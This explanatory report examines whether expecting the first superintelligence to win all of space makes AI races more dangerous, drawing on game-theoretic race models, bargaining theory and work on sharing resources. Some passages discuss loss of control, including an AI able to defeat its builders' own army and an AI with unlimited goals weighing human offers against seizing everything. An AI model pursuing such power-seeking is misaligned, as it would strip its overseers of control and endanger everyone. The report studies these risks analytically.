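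The blogger Scott Alexander, whom the post mentions as perhaps holding the view it criticises, answered that the survival of property is at least possible. AI companies train their systems to follow a written specification for their behaviour. Nobody in mainstream research is trying to build an AI that redistributes all wealth, and anyone who wanted to change the specification in secret would have to get past the company's safety staff, its shareholders and the government. If superintelligence follows such a document as its writers intended, today's economy could develop into the next one without a break, and money might keep its value. Critics in the discussion said that current systems still cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't really absorbed their specifications, and that companies wrote those specifications for chatbots.

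Another reader put more than 90% probability on outcomes in which the AI doesn't care about property rights, but described how people could end up with galaxies anyway. In this scenario, a small group, perhaps a company's board, controls the first superintelligence. Its members disagree about what to do with the universe, so they divide it and build the next generation of AI to enforce the division. The post's author thought such a group would have to be tiny, because otherwise one member would quickly use the AI to get rid of the rest. Someone else asked why the members would include ordinary shareholders when they could take equal shares themselves.

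One commenter defended property with an idea from biology. In a well-known model of animal conflict, players who let whoever arrived first keep a prize do better than those who always fight and those who always give way. Wolf packs keep surprisingly strictly to their own territories, and AIs might likewise respect existing claims so as not to weaken the rule that protects their own. But the rule works because fights hurt both sides, and a superintelligence might lose very little by fighting humans. Humans also wouldn't have reached the galaxies they claimed to own.

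The post's argument is strongest against people who expect to be paid through the legal system, such as an engineer with stock options. It is weaker against a government or a company boss who expects to command the AI directly, since someone with that much power wouldn't need a court to recognise the claim. Their success depends on whether they can keep control of the AI. Even a small chance of that might be enough to change the plans of somebody who values resources in proportion to their quantity, because such a person values a one-in-ten chance of 10 billion galaxies as much as one billion for certain. That person should still want to avoid anything that lowers the chance, and racing might lower it a lot.

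### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for a race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. They start from the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed about this, and concerned above all with their own survival. They find that a country acting on these assumptions would face dangers at each step on the way to winning.

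The first is war. Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could retaliate. If superintelligence could take that ability away, China or Russia would see an American project to build it as an existential threat and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. They could limit the attack to conventional weapons or hacking, hoping the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. In one war game about a race to advanced AI, the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

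A country could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would have nobody to race against. Hiding the project would be difficult because it would involve so many buildings, power lines and researchers. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety. Spying wouldn't help either, since the leader would lose its lead if rivals could steal the technology, and they would have more reason to attack if they couldn't.

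The next danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the racers' assumption makes it worse and more likely. A system that can defeat every army can also defeat the army of the country that built it. And for one country to get such an advantage before others catch up, AI would have to improve extremely fast at the critical point. Methods that controlled earlier systems might then fail on the new one, and there would be very little time to invent better ones. Competition adds to the danger by drawing money and people away from work on control.

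Even if a country avoided both war and loss of control, the few people in charge of the project, whether in a company or in the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens that the country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably end liberal democracy in the United States, which is what advocates of racing say they want to protect. A race also requires speed and secrecy, so the public would have little chance to set limits beforehand.

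A racer has to get past all of these dangers. If the chance of getting past each were 70%, the chance of getting past all of them would be about one in three. The last danger, concentrated power at home, deters only some people. A president who wants to remain a president in a democracy would see it as a disaster, but someone planning a coup would race in order to achieve it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that two rational states face a "trust dilemma", a game in which each would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race if the other races. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where the first number in each cell is A's and the second is B's:

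| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, a state that cheats on a partner who holds back gets 2 instead of 10, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A state also doesn't need to be sure that its partner will hold back. If q is the chance that B holds back, A expects 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so A should hold back whenever q is at least one in nine. Katzke and Futerman chose these numbers only as an illustration, but they conclude more generally that when a race is dangerous enough, even imperfect inspections can support an agreement.

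They also show how rational states could end up racing anyway. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. China would then either lose control or dominate the United States. A state that puts its own survival first counts these outcomes as equally bad, so it will accept the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one. In this argument, racing is self-defeating only when each side can expect the other to stop.

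### What a believer would do

The states in *The Manhattan Trap* want to survive but don't want to expand. Suppose a government wanted the galaxies and therefore valued racing alone at V instead of 2, after allowing for all the dangers, while the other payoffs stayed the same. It should then hold back only if the chance that its rival will do so is at least 1/(11 − V). At V = 9, that threshold is 50%. Above V = 10, the government would rather race even if its rival were certain to hold back, so for that government the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

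The other payoffs might change too. If both sides could hold back now and still expand into space later, holding back would also become more valuable, and the original conclusion could still be right. A rational actor who wants to expand into space should therefore ask whether waiting would mean losing the chance, and how likely anyone who rushes is to still be in control at the end.

Someone convinced that the first mover gets everything may not consider waiting, because they already believe that waiting means losing. People who want a prize that badly can easily overestimate their chance of controlling the AI or keeping a project secret. Their decisions would be no safer even if they were wrong about the prize in space.

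The belief can also change the plans of a government that doesn't hold it. Suppose Beijing has no interest in other galaxies but thinks Washington wants them enough to race whatever China does. That puts q at zero in the table, so Beijing's best response is to race.

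## The view that space is large enough to share

A government that believes it could win all of space might still prefer to share it, because even a small part would give it far more than it knows how to use. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that when resources are fixed, one side can gain only what the other loses, but that rivals who expect resources to grow enormously have much less reason to fight over the split. The title refers to a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

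Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that as long as nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence, the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. They also argue that a country in the lead should much prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing.

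### A sure fifth or a one-in-five chance of everything

In each comparison, the sure share and the gamble give the same amount on average, so which one an actor prefers depends on how much each extra unit is worth to them. Suppose all of space is worth 10 billion times an actor's present wealth, and the value of gaining x times present wealth is ln(1 + x), the natural logarithm. Once the gain is large, each doubling adds about the same value, whether from a million to two million times present wealth or from a billion to two billion. These values are satiable, meaning extra resources matter less and less once there is plenty. With linear values, twice the resources are always twice as good.

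| | Satiable values | Linear values |
|---|---|---|
| **A sure 20%** | 21.4 | 2 billion |
| **A 20% chance of everything** | 4.6 | 2 billion |
| **A sure 80%** | 22.8 | 8 billion |
| **An 80% chance of everything** | 18.4 | 8 billion |

With satiable values, owning all of space is worth 23.0, and owning a fifth of it provides 93% of that value. An actor guaranteed that fifth should gamble it only if the chance of winning everything were above 93%. A one-in-five chance of everything is worth no more than a sure gain of 99 times the actor's present wealth, which is about one hundred-millionth of space.

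This calculation favors the gamble because the loser keeps all its present wealth. If the loser kept only a hundredth of it, the one-in-five chance would be worth 0.9 instead of 4.6.

If an actor values resources logarithmically, holding 90% of a total instead of 50% is worth about 0.59 more, however large the total is. A larger total therefore leaves the value of the bigger share unchanged but gives an actor who tries for it more to lose. Drexler compares a total that grows by half with one that grows 1,000-fold. For two sides that start out equal, each side's gain can be measured by the logarithm of how many times richer it becomes. If the total grows by half, an equal split is worth 0.41 to each side and a 90% share is worth 0.99, so trying for 90% makes sense if the chance of ending up with no gain is below 59%. If the total grows 1,000-fold, the values are 6.9 and 7.5, and trying for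 90% makes sense only if that chance is below 8%.

Drexler thinks real people would be less greedy than this. Most people with $100,000 a year would care a lot about doubling it, and much less about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million, although the two doublings count equally on a logarithmic scale. He adds that trying to take nearly everything would provoke opposition, while a split that looks reasonably fair would attract support.

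People may feel the same way about power. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) write in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. That is plausible, though perhaps less true of people who compete to run countries and large companies.

Satiable wants could become extremely cheap to meet. By Bostrom and colleagues' figures, a world economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size could give every person $40,000 a year for 5% of its output. At 10 billion times its 2017 size, it could do so for less than a billionth. They therefore think that in a very rich world, it matters most that whoever holds the resources gives away at least something. They call this willingness to give even a tiny share "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small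 quantity. If everyone could count on it, losing the race would be much less frightening, because even a hundred-millionth of space would make the loser about 100 times richer. But a share that depends on the winner's generosity isn't guaranteed.

### Why linear values leave less room for a deal

The table gives someone with linear values no reason to prefer the sure share. They might still prefer it because the race itself destroys things. Let w be an actor's chance of winning if the race doesn't end in disaster, d the chance that it does, and b the fraction of the prize that the racers waste. The actor's expected share from racing is

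w(1 − d)(1 − b).

If two equal rivals race with a 10% chance of disaster and no waste, each can expect 45% of space, so both do better by agreeing to take half each. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues more generally that agents with different values may all do better on average by compromising than by fighting for everything.

The room for agreement is narrow, however, since the rivals in this example would accept only divisions between 45:55 and 55:45. If both had satiable values, each would settle for about three millionths of space. If each overestimated its chance of winning at 60%, rivals with linear values would each demand at least 54% of space. Those demands total more than 100%, so they would race. Rivals with satiable values would each still settle for less than a ten-thousandth, so a deal would remain possible despite their overconfidence.

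Actors can also gain by trading if they want different things. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes one group that wants a pleasant, fairly conventional society and another that wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it hoped for. This works because the first group is satisfied with one galaxy in 10 billion. If both groups had linear values, they would probably gain much less from trade. For example, if two people each want as much worship as possible, but of different gods, a star devoted to one god can't also be devoted to the other.

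Sharing also leaves rivals with the means to make threats. If one owner cares about animals and another doesn't, the second can threaten to mistreat animals on a vast scale unless the first hands over resources. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* describes groups that might change their own values, or commit in advance to following through, to make such threats believable. Someone who takes this risk seriously may see complete control as protection, even if a small share would meet all their other goals.

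### Who might always want more

Some utilitarians have linear values, because they think twice as many happy lives are twice as good. Someone with a religious or political cause might want as many worlds as possible to follow it.

Selfish people could have linear values too. Forethought gives the example of someone who thinks 2,000 years of bliss would be twice as good as 1,000, or who wants thousands of blissful copies of themselves. A mind needs energy to keep running, so its lifespan might grow roughly in proportion to the resources it owned. Bostrom and colleagues add that people who expect to live that long may start to care about resources that take a very long time to reach, which weakens the earlier argument that no leader would benefit from distant galaxies.

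Few people behave today as if they had linear values, but this is less reassuring than it seems. Imagine a person whose values are satiable except for a very slight wish to own more for its own sake. Their value is

ln(1 + x) + x/100,000,000.

If this person became 1,000 times richer, the first part would give them 6.9 and the second 0.00001, which is probably too little for even them to notice. If they gained all of space, the first part would give them 23 and the second 100. Someone with purely satiable values would need at least a 93% chance of getting all of space to give up a guaranteed fifth of it, but this person would accept a 34% chance. A preference too weak to affect any decision on Earth could therefore determine what they did about space.

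Forethought expects that as people become extremely rich, they will first meet the wants that can be fully satisfied, then spend nearly everything on whatever they tire of most slowly. That might be an altruistic project, or it might be shrines to themselves. Today's billionaires are weak evidence that it usually wouldn't be altruism. They have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Their giving doesn't show whether their selfish wants would ever run out, because even a billionaire can't yet buy another thousand years of life.

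Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear values as in the general population. If 1% of all people were altruists of this kind, 90% of people with linear values would still want something else. Bargaining may also get harder with time. People who aren't yet rich might accept a deal that covers their satiable wants, but once they have everything that money can easily buy, only their linear wants are left to bargain over.

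Nobody knows whether advanced AI systems would have linear values. A system trained to maximize some quantity without limit might want every galaxy. But a system could also learn limited goals, which people might be able to satisfy with few resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that letting AI systems own property and make contracts could reduce their incentive to seize power, since they could pursue their goals openly. This would work best with a system that had limited goals, because one with linear values would weigh whatever people offered it against its chance of taking everything.

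### Hanson's cosmic commons

Even if most people would be content with a share, a few who only wanted to expand might end up with most of space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) explains how this could happen. He wrote the paper partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, and his colonists could belong to any species.

In his model, a probe reaches a star or some other useful place and builds a colony there, and the colony later launches more probes. Nobody enforces property rights over empty places, so the first to arrive takes them. Colonists differ in what they want, and their descendants mostly share their preferences.

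Consider the colonies at the very front of this expansion. A colony that can afford N probes launches them, and A probes have to set out for one to survive the trip. If N is greater than A, each colony leaves more than one successful descendant on average. Some colonists could then give up part of that surplus to go faster, by leaving earlier or flying further, and still not die out. They would pull ahead and become the new front. The same thing would happen again until no surplus was left, so at the front

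N = A.

If only one probe in a million survives, for example, a colony at the front that builds a million probes ends up with one successor, so all its growth has gone into replacing losses. This is how the "locusts" described earlier could win, since colonists who use any resources to live well fall behind. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

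The model gives people with linear values a strong reason to make a deal, because a race of this kind could waste much of what they want. It also suggests that an agreement among contented people would fail if it left the frontier open to anyone. Forethought's proposed nightwatchman, the AI that would travel on every probe, could address this by refusing to let probes leave if they broke rules against wasteful racing.

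The waste may not be so complete. The winners in Hanson's model emerge after many generations of short trips. Sandberg points out in *Space races* that settlers who travel very long distances go through only a few generations, so selection has much less time to work. Hanson also expects the first wave to leave behind resources that can't support fast growth, possibly including most starlight, and slower settlers could use them later. He assumes colonists don't mind risk, and he leaves property rights and cooperation between colonies for others to study.

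The model also doesn't imply that anyone should rush to leave. In the two cases Hanson could work out, colonists who want their descendants to keep up with the front shouldn't launch until growth at home slows. Until then, they do best to build up industry where they are, as in Sandberg's model of two rival groups.

### Wanting more than a rival has

Some people care less about how much they have than about having more than somebody else. Economists call what these people want positional goods. More resources can't increase the supply of such goods; for example, only one country can be the most powerful. Forethought gives the example of a person who wants more galaxy-sized works of art than their "cosmic rival" has.

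Someone who cares only about rank gains nothing from a sure fifth of space if a rival has the other four-fifths. They should prefer a one-in-five chance of everything, because it gives them a one-in-five chance of being ahead. Conflict over rank is therefore harder to settle than conflict between people with linear values, who would find the two options equally good, and more space wouldn't make it easier to settle.

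If only one side cares about rank, the two can still make a deal in which that side takes 80% and the other takes 20%, which gives someone with satiable values nearly all they could want. If both sides insist on being ahead, no division satisfies both. The United States and China might be in this second position, since politicians in both countries often talk about leading the world. It is hard to tell how much of this talk comes from pride and how much from fear of what the country in the lead could do to the other.

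Drexler accepts that concern for status limits his argument. He thinks abundance would help somewhat, because huge gaps in wealth would be easier to live with if everyone were rich, but he says the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". He also thinks a side with fewer resources could still be secure against a much richer neighbour, but leaves the argument for this to other work.

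A government deciding whether to accept a fifth of space would care a great deal about whether it could defend its share. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, a small owner in a distant galaxy might be quite safe. But the people making the deal would live on Earth, where a country with four times its neighbour's resources could probably threaten it. The weaker government might want to be ahead only because it feared an attack, and a larger total to share wouldn't remove that fear. It would need some assurance that the stronger side couldn't take its share later, which depends on how the two sides write and enforce the agreement.

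## Whether a larger prize leads rivals to take more risks

A government that would be happy with a fifth of space may still skip safety tests if winning is the only way to be sure of getting anything. Researchers have used game theory to work out how much risk rivals in such a race would take. Their models are about AI on Earth, but nearly all include some measure of how much better it is to win than to lose, and a prize in space would change that difference.

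### Skill, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. That team's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

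Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more capability decides who wins and the less a team can gain by skimping on safety.

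In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level s, and one of them cuts its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra chance of winning gains it se. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

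se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

When every team knows all the capabilities, the result depends on the leader's margin Δ over the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety level s only by lowering its own safety level to just below s − Δ. Overtaking would be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up and losing is worth s(1 − e), so it accepts defeat if Δ is at least es. The leader can therefore keep a safety level of at most Δ/e without being overtaken. Its precautions increase with its margin, from almost none when it is barely ahead to all of them when it leads by e or more.

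At μ = 1.5, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Lower enmity between teams always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but not when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

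Surprisingly, information tends to increase the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, as does one that knows a rival is close behind, while a team that knows nothing behaves as if it were average. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. However, the middle row of the table shows that once teams know their own strength, learning everyone else's can slightly reduce the danger if enmity is low.

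The model has no separate number for the size of the prize, because success is always worth 1. Multiplying the value of every outcome by a million would change nothing. The prize matters only through e, which is the difference between winning and losing divided by the difference between winning and disaster. Suppose everyone who avoids disaster keeps something worth B, and the winner also gets a prize worth P. Then

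e = P/(B + P).

This value is 0.5 when the prize P equals B, about 0.91 when P is ten times B, and never more than 1. For two teams that know nothing about capabilities, at μ = 1.5, the chance of disaster would be zero at P = B, about 18% at P = 10B, and at most 25% however large the prize. A bigger prize therefore makes the race more dangerous, but raising it from ten times B to ten billion times B adds only about seven percentage points.

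The paper leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Some people might reach that point if they believed the winner would control space permanently, because they could think a hated regime ruling 10 billion galaxies would be worse than human extinction.

### Models that change the prize or the loser's payoff

Later models mostly keep this structure and change how the payoffs work. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same payoffs to study a pledge by AI companies to share very large profits. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the winner gets 1, the losers get 0, and in a disaster every player suffers a separate loss. In that model, making the prize ten times larger is equivalent to cutting both the loss from a disaster and the price of computing power to a tenth.

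*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tests the effect of a larger prize most directly. In it, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Faster research adds to a danger they all share, and a catastrophe at any lab leaves every lab with nothing. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a base value and one also wins a commercial prize. Finishing a year ahead of a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize over that rival by 2.5, but doesn't guarantee it.

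In the model, when the prize equals one lab's base value, the labs' choices create a 49% chance of catastrophe. The chance rises to 75% when the prize is three times the base value and 81% when it is nine times. In that last case, the labs devote 95% of their computing power to capability research, the maximum allowed. If speed had no effect on who won, the risk would be 12%.

Gan didn't estimate the 75% from data. It comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the racing labs would match the scenario's pace. What the model adds is the comparison between prizes, and its explanation of why labs refuse to slow down. A lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by at least

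Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly speed affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With Gan's numbers this comes to 8.3% a month, and 7.5 points of it come from competition for the prize. If the labs chose a common pace together, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. Since π is a share, it can't exceed 1. Gan's main case already has it at one half, so even an infinite prize could only double those 7.5 points.

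In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues change the loser's payoff instead. Two states each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. If the outcome is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the winner takes everything. If control is lost, both states lose C. The chance of losing control is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

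For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable at W = 1 only if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. At W = 0.7, which leaves more for the loser, the threshold falls to 0.8. If the other state is already racing, a state has reason to pause only if losing control is at least 8.9 times as bad as winning is good, or 5.9 times at W = 0.7. Leaving more for the loser therefore makes pausing easier in both situations, but stopping a race is still much harder than avoiding one.

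A harsher result comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two rivals decide when to deploy an AI system worth V. It costs I to deploy and works safely with probability π. If it works, the one who deployed it gets a fraction 1 − S of its value and the other gets S. If it fails, both lose D. A rival is indifferent between leading and following when

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I = SπV − (1 − π)D.

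The catastrophe term is the same on both sides, so it cancels, leaving

V = I/((1 − 2S)π).

Above this threshold, each side would rather deploy than let the other do so, however terrible the catastrophe would be. A larger prize makes the threshold easier to exceed. Compared with when the loser gets nothing, the threshold is about 1.7 times as high if the loser gets a fifth of the prize, and five times as high if the loser gets two-fifths. With an equal split, neither side has any reason to rush.

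The cancellation depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy the AI at that moment, and that it will be equally dangerous whoever does. This may describe the last days of a race, when a rival is ready to deploy. A year earlier, one side's decision to wait might lead the other to wait too, and then D would matter a great deal. Tan accepts that the model covers a race already underway, and contrasts it with work on whether states would start one.

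If each rival believes its own AI is more likely to be safe than the other's, the catastrophe term no longer cancels. A larger D then gives each of them more reason to deploy first, so fear of disaster speeds up the race.

### The case that rivals would restrain themselves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by letting rivals watch and respond to each other. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1. The firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits only if the leading AI goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle.

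A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's improves. If the effective hazard, roughly the average danger of racing, is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these two thresholds, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

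So greater danger can restrain these firms, which is the opposite of Tan's result. They can slow down before anyone is about to deploy, and each knows that if it starts racing, its rival can too.

A firm's gain from its own progress (α) and its loss from a rival's progress (β) also have different effects. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Raising α to 3 moves them to 1 and 1.5, so racing becomes possible at higher levels of danger. Raising β to 1.5 instead lowers the first cut-off to 0.25 and leaves the second at 1. The firms can then hold back in more situations, because racing together has become less profitable for both.

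This is the strongest reason to doubt that a worse outcome for the loser must make a race more dangerous, but it depends on the loser being able to retaliate. The firms in this model earn profits continuously, and neither ever wins for good. If the leader could shut its rival out of space permanently, the rival's threat to race later would have little effect.

The model also complicates the finding that information is dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't react, so knowing that a rival is close only leads them to take more risk. Openness seems more useful when rivals can respond to cheating than when they can only see how close the race is.

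### A toy model of two rivals

A simpler model, made up for this report, shows the effect of a larger prize more clearly. Its numbers are illustrative and aren't forecasts. Two rivals choose their levels of haste, x₁ and x₂, which add up to X. The chance of disaster is 1 − exp(−X), and a disaster leaves both with nothing. Otherwise rival 1 wins with probability x₁/X, so a rival who works twice as hastily as the other is twice as likely to win. Winning is worth V and losing is worth L.

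Rival 1 can expect

U₁ = e^(−X) [L + (V − L)x₁/X].

A little more haste has two effects. It makes a disaster more likely, which puts everything in the square brackets at risk, and it improves rival 1's chance of winning. Rival 1 has no reason to change its haste when these effects balance:

L + (V − L)x₁/X = (V − L)(X − x₁)/X².

If the rivals are alike, each contributes half the haste, so x₁ = X/2. The left side becomes (V + L)/2 and the right side becomes (V − L)/(2X), which gives

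X = (V − L)/(V + L).

If both survivors keep a base value B and the winner also gets a prize P, then V = B + P and L = B, so X = P/(2B + P). If the loser gets part of the prize, V falls and L rises by the same amount.

| Prize | Loser's share of the prize | X | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = B | None | 0.33 | 28% |
| P = 10B | None | 0.83 | 57% |
| P = 10 billion B | None | 1.00 | 63% |
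| P = 10B | 20% | 0.50 | 39% |
| P = 10B | 40% | 0.17 | 15% |

The rivals' haste depends on the gap between the values of winning and losing, relative to their total. If both V and L become a thousand times larger, X stays the same, because each side has a thousand times more to gain from haste and a thousand times more to lose in a disaster. This is why the risk in the table never exceeds 63%, however large the prize. It is also why sharing the prize lowers the risk whatever the prize's size. With a prize of 10 billion B, giving the loser 40% of it would cut the risk from 63% to 18%.

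How much a prize in space would add therefore depends on what the rivals already expect on Earth. If the winner on Earth would gain only as much as each side already has, adding space could raise the risk from 28% to nearly 63%. If the prize on Earth were already ten times what each side has, space could add only about six percentage points. If the loser on Earth would lose everything anyway, L = 0 and the risk is 63% whatever V is.

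This upper limit disappears if someone thinks losing would be worse than a disaster. Suppose winning is worth 10 and a rival's win is worth −5. Then X = 3 and the chance of disaster is 95%. In this model, fear of what a rival would do with the galaxies raises the risk of disaster far more than the desire to own them does.

The belief also matters when only one side holds it. If one rival thinks the prize is worth 10B and the other thinks it is worth B, the total haste is about 0.48 and the chance of disaster is 38%, compared with 28% if neither expected a large prize. Both sides face the extra danger, but the believer does almost all the extra rushing and wins about 65% of the races that don't end in disaster.

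V and L stand for how much the rivals care about each outcome, so even with the same galaxies at stake, P could be enormous for someone with linear values and modest for someone with satiable values.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that delay has no downside, so two rivals who could make a binding agreement would move extremely slowly, whereas real governments and companies want medicines and profits soon. It also assumes that both rivals are equally skilled and agree about the danger. They choose how fast to move only once, without watching each other, which rules out the kind of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe. Finally, the model assumes that the loser trusts the winner to hand over the loser's share, and that neither side can attack the other.

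### The rival that is falling behind

Race models disagree about what a laggard does. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a runner-up that knows it is far behind gives up, which lets the leader be careful. Roussel and colleagues find a more troubling possibility, called "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. If W = 1 again, but the leader would win 90% of the time when both states behaved alike, the leader prefers to pause as long as the laggard does, even if losing control would be no worse than losing the race. The laggard would join the pause only if losing control were at least 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. At W = 0.7 this threshold falls to 2.3, so a smaller winner's advantage helps most with the side that is behind.

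Tan expects something similar near the end of a race. If a laggard learns from inspections that its rival is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a share of the prize for the loser.

A laggard can also use force. The usual explanation of why countries fight when they could make a deal is the bargaining theory of war that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to conflict between people and AI systems. War is destructive, so there should always be some division of what is in dispute that both sides prefer to fighting. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if one can't trust the other to keep the deal.

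A rapid shift in power creates this second problem. The rising side can promise to be generous later, but by then it will be strong enough to break the promise. Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed more generally that a deal can fail when the declining side expects to lose more from the shift than the two sides together would gain by avoiding war.

An invented example shows why the size of the prize matters. Suppose a lagging country has a 40% chance of winning a war against its rival today and would lose 20 by fighting, whatever the outcome. The winner would get what the two countries now share, worth 100, and all future gains. If the lagging country doesn't fight, its rival will soon be too strong to challenge and will keep all the future gains.

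If the future is also worth 100, fighting gives the laggard 0.4 × 200 − 20 = 60. The leader can prevent a war by handing over 60 of the 100 that exists today. But if the future includes the solar system and is worth 1,000, fighting gives the laggard 0.4 × 1,100 − 20 = 420. The leader can't match this even by giving up everything it has now. Both would still be better off with peace, because war destroys value and the laggard would accept a guaranteed share of about 38% of the total. They fight because the leader can't credibly guarantee that share.

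In this example, the laggard's temptation to attack grows with the prize, with no upper limit like the toy model's 63%. It would grow much more slowly if the laggard had satiable values, and it depends on the laggard expecting to be permanently excluded.

Sabotage may be more attractive than war because it costs less and only has to slow the leader down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that fear of sabotage already limits what the major powers can do. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state aggressively tries to dominate through AI, its rivals disable the project, perhaps by quietly corrupting its training runs or, if that fails, by attacking its data centres. They have reason to do so whether they expect the state to lose control of its AI or to use it against them.

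If this threat works, a larger prize might not produce a faster race, because a leader that expects sabotage gains little by speeding up. But a larger prize would also give rivals a stronger motive to carry out the threat, and they might do so by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let others see enough of what happens inside them to avoid false alarms. The threat works only while rivals can reach the equipment. If a government thought its opponent was about to move its industry off Earth, it might decide it had to act before the move.

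Katzke and Futerman point out in a footnote that a slow, visible lead gives rivals more time to act than a sudden breakthrough. They also explain that the laggards in the war game mentioned earlier felt justified in attacking because no treaty protected their independence once somebody else had the AI.

### Evidence that could settle the question

In most of the formal models, a race gets more dangerous when winning becomes better and losing doesn't. But the models assume that people weigh risks and rewards consistently, so their similar results are weak evidence about how a president or a chief executive would behave.

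In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants in a simple race repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate money, but it also added to a private risk of losing that money, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Unsafe choices were linked to early habits, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and attitudes to risk. This fits the idea that losing matters a lot to people. But the experiment varied only the maximum risk, so it can't show how a larger prize would affect people's choices.

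*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had AI models play a similar race and found that their strategies were more extreme than people's. The winner's prize was always 100. Only the winner could suffer the setback, and the loser kept whatever it had already earned, so coming second was safe. In the AI race that people worry about, a disaster would also ruin the loser.

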